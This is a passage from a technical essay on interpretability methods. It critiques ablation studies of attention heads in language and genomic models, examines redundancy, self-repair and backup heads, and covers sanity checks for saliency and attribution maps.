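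If a removal has no effect, the researcher has to show that it changed something inside the model. In a post about the Geneformer study, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov recommends measuring how far the logits or the internal activity move. This catches code that never applied the intervention and replacements that were too similar to the original. Removing a head whose output was already close to zero also changes nothing, but that is a valid finding that the head contributed almost nothing on that input. It is also useful to check that the procedure itself causes no change. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly.

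Finally, the output being measured has to come after the removed component. A transformer computes its layers in order, so a change in layer 14 can affect layer 15 and the logits but not the attention weights in layer 13. This is easier to get wrong when the output is an attention score than when it is a prediction.

### The first head removals

Researchers first removed attention heads to find out how many a transformer needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time. According to the review by Kadem and Zheng, Michel's team tested BERT's 144 heads on several tasks and found that most contributed very little.

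In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head of a translation model a gate that training could close. For English to Russian, they closed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the half that processes the original sentence. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by only 0.15. Heads with specialised roles were closed last, and many of those roles made linguistic sense, so in this model a plausible role went together with real importance.

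The gates closed during training, so the remaining heads may have adjusted to the loss of the others. The small drop therefore shows that a model can perform nearly as well with ten encoder heads, but not that the original model made no use of the other 38. Some heads may be surplus, though. In the small artificial model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), which had H heads and F hidden features to detect, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss. A head's importance can also depend on the context and on the other heads, according to later research cited in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025).

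### Removing Geneformer's "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov removed heads to test whether Geneformer relies on those that match known gene regulation. The larger Geneformer model has 324 heads, 18 in each layer. Kendiukhov ranked them by how well each head's attention weights identified known regulatory pairs from the TRRUST database. Single-head AUROCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.75.

Kendiukhov then zeroed the best-matching heads and repeated the earlier test of how well attention scores pick out the genes that responded to each of 280 knockdowns. With all heads in place, the AUROC was 0.704. Without the 50 best-matching heads it was 0.701, a difference that could easily be chance. Without 20 random heads it was 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. The table gives the drop for each number of heads:

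| Number of heads zeroed | Drop for the heads that best match TRRUST | Drop for random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones, and the post calls them "the most dispensable for the model's actual computation". The last row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion. Removing 50 random heads did less damage than removing either 20 random heads or the 50 best-matching heads, although neither drop from removing 50 heads is statistically distinguishable from zero.

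The likely reason is that each random result comes from a single draw. The test for statistical significance compares the 280 knockdowns with and without one particular set of heads. It shows that those 20 heads affected the score, but not that 20 random heads usually do. In an earlier round of the experiment, Kendiukhov drew three random sets. Removing one lowered the score by 0.0028, and removing either of the others lowered it by less than 0.001. The largest drop in the table is also small, at about 3.5 per cent of the score's lead over guessing.

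### A score computed too early

A more serious problem is that Geneformer never predicted the outcome of a knockdown in this experiment. According to an overview in the supplement, the score for the head removals was attention from the altered model, so the AUROC measures how well the remaining attention weights rank the genes.

That these weights came from layer 13 is an inference, but the results point to it clearly. The AUROC before any removal is the one for layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance as the main layer. Zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the score by exactly zero. So did zeroing the feed-forward network in layer 15, and those in layers 13 to 15 together. A feed-forward network processes each position separately after the attention step of its layer, so even the one in layer 13 comes too late to affect that layer's attention weights. Zeroing the feed-forward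 network in layer 8, by contrast, lowered the score by 0.0053. The score must therefore depend on weights from after layer 8 and no later than layer 13. (Some tests in the supplement mention a layer 18 while others number the 18 layers from 0, so the label may be off by one.)

Kendiukhov interprets the exactly zero changes in score as evidence that the signal is spread redundantly over the network. But redundancy would probably leave at least tiny changes in some of the 280 knockdowns. A score computed before the removed parts can't change when they are removed, so removing them can't show whether the model needs them.

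The same problem affects the comparison with random heads. Layers 0 to 12 contain 234 of the 324 heads, so a random set of 20 would have about 14 heads that can influence layer 13. The best-matching heads probably lie later on average, because the match with TRRUST peaks in layers 15 and 16. At least some must come early enough to have an effect, since removing them shifted the results slightly. But when Kendiukhov used a ranking that also favored heads in layers that did well on the knockdown test, removing the top five or top ten changed nothing, as one would expect if all ten came too late. The experiment therefore can't distinguish heads that the model doesn't need from heads that come too late to affect the score.

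The logits lie after every layer, and they give a different picture. For six interventions, Kendiukhov measured how far the logits moved, using cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

| Intervention | Change in the logits | Size of the change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights in the 5 best-matching heads | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Equal weights in the 10 best-matching heads | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
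| Equal weights in 10 random heads | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| Zero the feed-forward network in layer 15 | 0.003 | exactly 0 |
| Zero the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.012 | exactly 0 |
| Zero the feed-forward network in layer 8 | 0.001 | 0.0053 |

The two interventions that hardly moved the logits changed the AUROC most. Kendiukhov reports that intervening on the best-matching heads moved the logits 23 times as much as intervening on random heads. This figure apparently comes from the second and third rows, whose rounded values give a ratio of 21. If so, it applies to making the attention weights equal in ten heads, not to zeroing 50 heads, and it again relies on one random set.

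Kendiukhov uses the factor of 23 to show that the interventions were strong enough to make the lack of an effect informative. This factor is also the only direct evidence here about the model's own output, and it counts against the claim that these heads are dispensable. But it doesn't establish that Geneformer uses them for regulation. Late heads may change the logits more because few layers remain to compensate, and a change in the logits doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse.

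The experiment shows only that the attention scores, apparently those of layer 13, predict the knockdowns about equally well with and without the heads that best match TRRUST. This agrees with the earlier finding that the attention scores add nothing to simple gene-level features such as variance. It is still unknown whether Geneformer uses these heads to predict hidden genes, the task it was trained on.

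A better test would hide some genes, zero the best-matching heads and measure how much worse the model predicts the hidden genes. It would then compare this with the effect of zeroing perhaps a hundred random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. If the best-matching heads carry information about regulation, predictions should worsen most for genes whose known regulators are present in the input.

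Kendiukhov also concluded from the removals that the useful computation lies in the values and the feed-forward networks. To follow this up, Kendiukhov scored pairs of genes in the supplement by the similarity of their attention outputs, which depend on the values. The best layer reached only 0.587 on the knockdowns, against 0.787 for the best layer of ordinary attention scores. But two genes can have similar outputs because they receive similar mixtures of information, without either receiving information from the other, so the low score is weak evidence about where the computation takes place.

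### Heads that resemble brain activity

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* by measuring how often the model answered correctly. They asked whether heads that resemble human brain activity are also the ones a language model needs. Human participants had seen seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chosen the eighth, here B, while electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera followed their eyes. Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters solved the same puzzles with words or symbols.

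For each head, Pinier and colleagues measured how much its output differed between each pair of the eight patterns, and compared these differences with those in the brain recordings. They also estimated each head's causal effect by patching, using the fast gradient approximation for most models. A head's similarity to the brain recordings was almost unrelated to its causal effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

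They then zeroed heads step by step in the order of each score. From the accuracy at each step, they subtracted the average accuracy after removing five random sets of the same size:

| Order of removal | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Representing the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
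| Resemblance to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |

Heads that resemble brain activity contribute to the models' performance, since removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But removing them did much less damage than removing the heads with a large causal effect. This comparison favors the causal heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the same kind of puzzle. It favors them less than it could have, because the researchers used open-ended questions to choose the heads and multiple-choice questions to test their removal.

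The brain score may also be imprecise, because eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and those pairs are not independent. An imprecise ranking behaves partly like a random one, so noisy measurement may explain part of the gap.

Some heads attend to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, the attention maps of these heads resembled where people looked, yet removing the heads was on average less damaging than removing random ones. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads that ranked highest for this kind of attention, out of 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent. Removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50 per cent. Random sets of this size include some important heads, which the ranking seems to have avoided.

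Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that their random sets don't match the chosen heads by layer, so the ranking may have avoided important layers instead of important heads. They also note that removing heads may have little effect because other heads do the same work. The results therefore support the claim that a plausible attention pattern is a poor guide to importance more strongly than the claim that any particular head is useless.

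### Rows and layers in genomic models

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, did match their controls by layer when they studied feed-forward networks in 22 text and genomic models. Each row of weights produces one of the numbers that the layer adds at each position, and in some models one row produces far larger numbers than the others. They set one such row in each model to zero and measured the increase in training loss, the error the model learned to minimise.

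In 20 of the 22 models, removing this row raised the loss more than the median of five random rows from the same layer. In 19, it raised the loss more than the median of the five other rows in that layer with the largest combined weights, though removing most of those had almost no effect. So an unusually active row is a good place to look for something the model needs. But the effects of removal ranged from a 0.8 per cent fall in the loss to a 699 per cent rise, and structural measures of how extreme a row was did not reliably predict the effect of removing it. One measure had a rank correlation with the effect of only 0.07.

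In GENERator, one of the genomic models, restoring the row's contribution only at the very beginning of the sequence repaired almost all of the damage. A reader who knew only that the row was essential might have assumed that it detects some important DNA pattern.

Choosing a whole layer raises a similar difficulty. Cho, Kim and Kim, in *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, compared the layers of two genomic models, NT-v2 and Evo 2, on 8,008 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a database of human variants and their links to disease. For each layer, they measured, as a single number, how far a variant shifts the model's internal activity at its position. They tested how well each layer's number alone classifies the variants, then combined all the numbers in one classifier and left out one layer at a time.

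In both NT-v2 and Evo 2, the layer that performed best alone differed from the layer whose removal hurt the combined classifier most. The best single layer was near the middle of both models, while the layer whose removal hurt most was earlier in NT-v2 and near the end in Evo 2. This can happen if neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information. Removing the best layer then has little effect because its neighbours make up for it, and a layer that performs poorly alone may matter more because it adds information the others lack.

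In NT-v2, the single number from a middle layer gave an AUROC 0.049 higher than the usual method, which averages 1,024 numbers over the positions in the last layer. But Cho and colleagues removed layers from the inputs of their classifier, not from the genomic models, so their result shows which layers contain useful information about the variants and which ones the classifier needs. To find out which layers NT-v2 itself depends on when it predicts DNA, they would have to change a layer inside the model and measure its predictions again.

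## Removing redundant parts together

If removing a part changes nothing, either the model doesn't use that part or something else can substitute for it. Earlier examples of substitutes included documents in which several sentences each indicated the topic, and genomic models whose neighbouring layers contained nearly the same information. Distinguishing between the two possibilities requires removing several parts at once, and it is hard to know which ones to remove.

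### Two copies of a motif

Suppose a network predicts binding whenever a sequence contains at least one intact copy of a motif. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if a copy is intact and 0 if a researcher has scrambled it. The output is

y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

Integrated gradients gave each of this function's two duplicate inputs a score of 0.5, although removing either one alone did not change the output. Scrambling both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient for each input is 0 because their sum starts at 2 and stays above 1 after a slight change.

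The two single effects add up to 0, while the joint effect is 1. The difference is called the interaction:

interaction = joint effect − effect of removing x₁ − effect of removing x₂

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that for larger groups the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more parts. Testing pairs may therefore not be enough. For example, if the sequence has three copies and one is sufficient, removing any two changes nothing.

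Shapley values, which average over all orders, involve only two orders here. Whichever copy goes first has an effect of 0, and whichever goes second has an effect of 1, so each copy gets ½. The two values add up to the joint effect, so no credit disappears. But quite different networks produce the same values:

| Network | Remove one copy | Remove both | Restore one copy after removing both | Shapley value of each copy |
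|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is enough: min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | 0 | −1 | +1 | ½ |
| Each copy adds half: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | −½ | −1 | +½ | ½ |
| Both copies are needed: min(x₁, x₂) | −1 | −1 | 0 | ½ |

A mutation in one copy would have no effect on the first network's prediction but would destroy the third's, even though the Shapley values are the same for both networks.

A worse problem with testing each part only in the intact model is that it can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant part. Suppose the first network also receives a third input, x₃ = 1, and ignores it. The gradient for x₃ is 0 and removing x₃ has no effect, exactly as for x₁. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a perfect backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activity, gradient and single-removal effect.

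### How networks make up for a removed part

Trained networks also contain redundancy that nobody designed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact. They removed whole attention layers by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts, and compared two effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect counts only what the layer itself adds to the logit, with all later layers held fixed. The total effect also includes the later layers' response.

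For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a removal can also damage later steps. In some examples, a later attention layer added more to the leading answer's logit than before the removal. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training, so training with missing parts can't explain these responses.

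*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes the same test with single heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. The compensation was common but irregular. For some heads, the effect of removal on a given token had no clear relation to the head's direct effect, and removal improved the prediction on some tokens.

Part of the compensation needs no other head or neuron, because layer normalisation amplifies what remains after a removal, the effect that GIM corrects for. If S is the number it divides by before the removal and S′ the number afterwards, then for a head in the last layer with nothing else after it

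change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

If a logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 rather than −0.5. The 2 per cent rescaling hides more than a third of the head's contribution. In the paper's measurements, normalisation compensated for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though the paper offers this figure only as a rough guide. It recommends either holding the divisor fixed during the removal or not replacing heads with zero, since zeroing them changes the overall size most.

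Other heads can also take over when some are removed. The best-studied case is GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name into the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

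They also removed the three heads while holding the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This test measures how much of the compensation came from the backups without removing what they normally contribute.

The amount of compensation differs a lot between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, gave the same kind of sentence to six Pythia models and removed enough name-copying heads to take away a similar contribution from each. Besides the backup heads, they tracked two heads in each model that lower the logit of the name the model is about to produce. Three of the six models, in logits:

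| Model | Contribution removed | Drop in margin | Drop with backups held fixed | Drop with backups and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the margin rose slightly, so an ordinary removal test would have suggested that these heads played no role. In the largest, about two thirds of the lost contribution reached the output. The main difference is in the suppressing heads, which subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact small model and only 0.2 in the intact large one, so the large model has less suppression to lose. The results come from one kind of sentence, but they rule out any standard correction factor for single removals.

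### Backups and counterweights

The suppressing heads were already counteracting the removed part, and after its removal they have less to counteract. This may not be compensation in the same sense as a backup taking on work it did not do before.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is generally gradual. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They changed the activity of these neurons in steps, from its value for a true statement to its value for the matching false one, or the reverse. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal fails would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from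 zero, and 52 of those contributed more to the verdict as the signal weakened.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence against any backup taking over. The lines run through averages over about 500 pairs of statements, so sudden switches at different thresholds could still average out to a line. A backup that takes over gradually would also produce the slope counted as a counterweight. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 fit that description, since their combined contribution was positive from the start. Gupta and colleagues found both processes in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. After they removed ten heads, weaker suppression restored 0.32 logits and the other components restored 0.51.

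Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than the earlier estimate. The two figures are hard to compare because removing a whole head usually shrinks the model's overall activity, while swapping a neuron's value for the opposite one may not.

Parts of a model often oppose each other even when none have been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, what each layer added to the model's internal activity pointed partly against what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The strength of the later layer's correction also depended on the earlier layer's output.

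How to interpret a small effect from removing one part depends on whether another part is its backup or its counterweight. Suppose head P adds 1 to the logit, and head N responds to P by subtracting 0.7. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3, which correctly measures P's net effect. Removing both heads also lowers it by 0.3. If N were a backup instead, removing both heads would lower the logit far more than removing P alone. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two cases by comparing the single and joint effects, provided they have found the right partner.

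### Choosing which parts to remove

With n parts there are 2ⁿ subsets, so nobody can try them all. The table gives the number of runs per input for a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 small:

| Procedure | Runs for n parts | Runs for 144 heads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part at a time | n | 144 | Parts with a substitute |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 10,296 | Groups in which any of three or more parts is enough |
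| Each part with and without a chosen set of s parts | 2(n − s) + 2 | 284 for a set of 3 | Substitutes for anything outside the set |
| Shapley values from m random orders | about n × m | 14,400 for 100 orders | Whether parts replace or need one another |
| All subsets | 2ⁿ | about 2 × 10⁴³ | Nothing |

Choosing groups in advance, based on what is already known, takes the least computation. In a DNA sequence, a researcher can search both strands for every match to the motif and scramble them all. Inside the model, natural groups are heads that do the same job and, within one head, positions whose values have the same effect on the output. If no group is obvious, using larger parts reduces the number of combinations to test. A sequence of 200 letters has 179,100 possible double mutations, but dividing it into 20 blocks of ten letters leaves 190 pairs of blocks.

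Removing a group of parts together can have a large effect even if some of them don't matter. If the model depends on part A but not part B, removing both has the same effect as removing A. Restoring each part alone shows which parts matter, because putting B back changes nothing.

Restoring parts is also a way to search for copies. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that removing parts one at a time from a normal run can't identify every member of a redundant group, while restoring them one at a time in a run on an altered input can. Restoring takes only one run per part, however many copies there are. It misses parts that the model needs together, so they combine both procedures. Parts found only by restoring are alternatives, and parts found only by removal are needed jointly.

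Gong and colleagues remove a set of parts already known to matter, then measure how much more damage removing each remaining part does than it did in the intact model. Starting from the three name-copying heads, this ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.603 for ordinary single removals. Starting from sets of three random heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the method was not simply finding heads that matter in any weakened model. Across other head types and prompts, the scores correlated only weakly with how much each head compensated (average rank correlation 0.12). The method can also fail if the starting set is too small. With three copies of a motif, removing one still leaves each of the others dispensable.

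Calculating exact Shapley values requires measuring every subset of parts, but removing parts in random orders gives an estimate. The researcher removes all the parts one by one in a random order, records the change at each step, repeats this with new orders, and averages the changes for each part. For one of two redundant motifs, each order gives either 0 or 1, so after 100 orders the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The researcher doesn't have to guess which parts belong together. But many of the measurements come from models with half or more of their parts missing, which may behave in ways unrelated to normal operation.

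Learned masks avoid listing subsets. Each part gets a number α between 0 and 1, and the model runs with

α × original value + (1 − α) × replacement value

Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers at once to keep the output while replacing as many parts as possible. According to Arora and colleagues, older versions are often unstable and require careful tuning, and they need a new mask for each number of parts kept. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, randomly varies how many parts are kept during training and learns a single ranking of all parts. They trained it for 5,000 steps in some tests, which can take far less computation than testing pairs when there are thousands of neurons.

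The parts kept by a mask trained to preserve the output are enough to produce it, but the parts it drops aren't necessarily irrelevant. If one copy of the motif is enough, the smallest set that preserves the prediction contains one copy, and the other looks unused. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest set whose removal destroys the output has to include every alternative. However, that set may leave out one of two parts that the model needs together.

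### Single or joint effect

Researchers disagree about which effect measures a part's importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* asks whether a head is irrelevant if the model fully compensates for its removal, or important despite that compensation. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acted in the intact network or to the parts that respond after its removal. Kadem and Zheng object that standard faithfulness tests assume parts are independent. They argue that when parts interact, importance isn't a property that a part has by itself.

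Removing a single part measures the effect of an event that can happen, such as one mutation in a sequence or an engineer deleting one head to save memory. It also disturbs the model less than removing a group, and the researcher can't pick a group that gives an impressive result. Larger removals can be misleading too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the margin by 3.68, less than removing only the 26 heads known to be involved in the task. Some of the other heads evidently lower the right answer's margin once those 26 are gone.

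The argument for measuring the joint effect is that removing parts one at a time can suggest that a prediction depends on nothing. In the two-motif network, removing either copy alone has an effect of 0, but removing both eliminates the prediction. Shapley values avoid this result by assigning ½ to each copy, but no removal that a researcher could carry out on that network has an effect of ½.

Edin and colleagues think that whether to remove parts one at a time or together depends on the causal question, which seems right. Removing one part shows what would happen if that part alone failed, while removing redundant parts together shows what the output depends on. People who publish a map usually mean that the model used the highlighted pattern, and testing that claim requires measuring the joint effect of all the pattern's copies.

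Neither effect shows how much each part contributed on a particular input. The name-copying heads and their backups can partly replace one another, but they contribute different amounts in the intact model. Measuring a head's contribution requires computing its direct effect or removing it while holding the backups fixed.

A report on the two-motif network might read, with invented numbers: "Scrambling the left copy alone lowered the logit by 0.05, and scrambling the right copy alone lowered it by 0.08. Scrambling both lowered it by 2.4, compared with an average of 0.1 for 100 pairs of other stretches of the same length. The prediction depends on at least one copy being intact." The report should also give the replacement value and list the groups tested. For removals inside the model, it should state whether later parts and normalisation were allowed to change as a result.

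If removing one head changes nothing measurable, a researcher can report that removing it alone had no measurable effect, but can't conclude that the model doesn't use it. Even if scrambling every copy of the motif together changes nothing, this only shows that the motif isn't necessary for that prediction. The network may still use the motif when it's present and rely on high GC content when it isn't. To check, the researcher would have to scramble the motif and change the GC content in the same sequence.

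## Testing the explanation method itself

When a map and a removal test disagree, either could be wrong, because nobody knows for certain what the model used. Researchers can avoid this problem by first trying the explanation method on a network for which they know, at least roughly, what a correct map looks like. They can create such a network by erasing what a trained network has learned, training one that has to use a planted feature, or setting every weight by hand.

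### Randomising the weights

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using networks that classify photographs, clothing and handwritten digits. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

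Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but can only guess on new ones, because the labels are unrelated to the images. Guided backpropagation maps of these networks still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

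The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but dropped to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 9 and 8, and the gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −2. The products are 0, 0, 9 and −16. With random gradients of −1, 2, −2 and 1, they are 0, 0, −18 and 8. The signs have flipped, but both maps highlight the two bright pixels. One-hot encoded DNA doesn't have this problem, because every position contains exactly one 1, so multiplying by the input can't make some positions stand out.

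The test is less good at ranking methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an almost perfect score. Researchers often compare the two maps A and B by structural similarity, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Noise has a covariance of about 0 with any other map, so this factor is close to 0, which counts as a large change. Plain gradients may pass partly because they are noisy. In a test that covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result under randomisation.

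Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make the output depend on it, whether their weights are trained or random. In networks with skip connections, much of the signal also bypasses a randomised layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 outputs were still clearly correlated with the original ones after a single layer was randomised.

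A revised test avoids the reward for noise by measuring how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies it to remote-sensing images, defines the score as

(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

A method that produces noise in both cases would score about 0.

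Whether a method fails the test can also depend on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map highlights it, and an untrained network's map may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore combined photographs from two groups of objects in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from only one group. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

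So guided backpropagation does depend on the network, at least on some tasks. But if the same network with random weights gives the same map, the map is no evidence of what the network learned, whether the method or the task is to blame. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT and other methods that leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomized. This is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network and still misrepresent what the network uses.

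### Planting a feature

To find out whether a map is right, the researcher has to know which feature the network uses. Adding a feature to the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. In the experiment with planted pairs of motifs, for example, a network could often succeed just by counting motifs.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, closed off such shortcuts in two steps. They gave each example a random new label, so that nothing in the original data predicted it. Then they changed the examples according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every photograph in one class. A network that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time, so one that is right 95 per cent of the time must be using it. The measure of a map is the share of its scores that falls on the changed region:

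share = sum of absolute scores in the region / sum of all absolute scores

For a nearly perfect network, this share should be close to 1.

They trained 100 networks on photographs of similar bird species, altered with watermarks, blurring, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. None of the five explanation methods tested on these networks consistently placed close to 100 per cent of its attribution on the changed region. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent where that region covered 40 per cent of the image. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although both were equally informative.

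Attention did much worse. Zhou, Booth and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other, so only these articles could be used to predict the label. A BiLSTM with an attention layer learned to do so with over 97 per cent accuracy. Yet the model put only 8.6 per cent of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words.

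In two further versions, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label and those in the other half did not. The table gives averages over 11 training runs, with standard deviations:

| Informative articles | Their share of words | Their share of attention | Uninformative articles' share of words | Their share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4 | – | – |
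| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 3.8% | 5.9% ± 4.0 |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 4.1% | 12.6% ± 9.3 |

The large spread in the second row comes from networks that differed only in their training run. One of them attended only to the informative articles and could have served as a clear example in a paper, but the other runs did not show this pattern.

These weights may still correctly describe what the attention layer copied. Since the BiLSTM had already mixed information across the words, the list of numbers for "beer" could record that "the" came before it. But a reader who took the words with the highest weights as the ones that mattered would have missed the articles, which were the only words that mattered. The test can be passed, since networks that first select some words and then classify the review from those alone picked out the articles almost perfectly in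 all but one of the settings.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run of this kind before anyone explains a real model. For the CTCF network, a researcher could shuffle the "bound" and "unbound" labels, insert a motif into every sequence now labeled "bound", and train the same kind of network on the altered data. She should then do a second dry run in which the two groups differ only in GC content. A method that finds the motif may well miss the difference in GC content, since even SHAP's results depended strongly on the kind of change. Both dry runs are easier than the real case, where a network can combine many weak features.

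### Building the network by hand

With a planted feature, the researcher knows what a trained network uses, but not how. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set all the weights by hand in four LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what came before. Each network does its task without error. One checks whether a string has more a's than b's, and one predicts the next closing bracket. The other two check whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with other letters allowed in between.

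The two pattern networks give the same answers, but one keeps counts and the other moves between a fixed set of states. For the string aacb, both output yes because of the two a's and the b. In the counting network, if either a is removed, the other still forms the pattern, so occlusion (replacing one symbol at a time with zeros) and gradient times input both gave the a's a score of 0.

Hao then removed the highest-scoring letter again and again until none of the four patterns was left. Every shortened string is still a valid input, so the usual objection to removal tests doesn't apply. The table shows what share of the string each method had to remove on average, and lower is better:

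| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network but did hardly better than random on the other, the state network. Only occlusion worked on the state network, though its maps were odd. That network resets to its starting state when it receives a symbol of all zeros, so occluding one letter also erased the effect of every letter before it.

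Hand-built networks also let Hao vary saturation. In the counting network, each letter moves a counter by v = tanh(u), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At u = 8, v is 1.000 and the slope of tanh is only about 0.0000005, so gradient times input gave every letter a score of almost zero. Integrated gradients still gave usable scores at u = 64, but its maps looked different at u = 8, 16 and 64, even though v differs by less than 0.001 between these networks. This is probably because a steeper curve levels off sooner along the path, so the scores come from points where little of the input is present yet.

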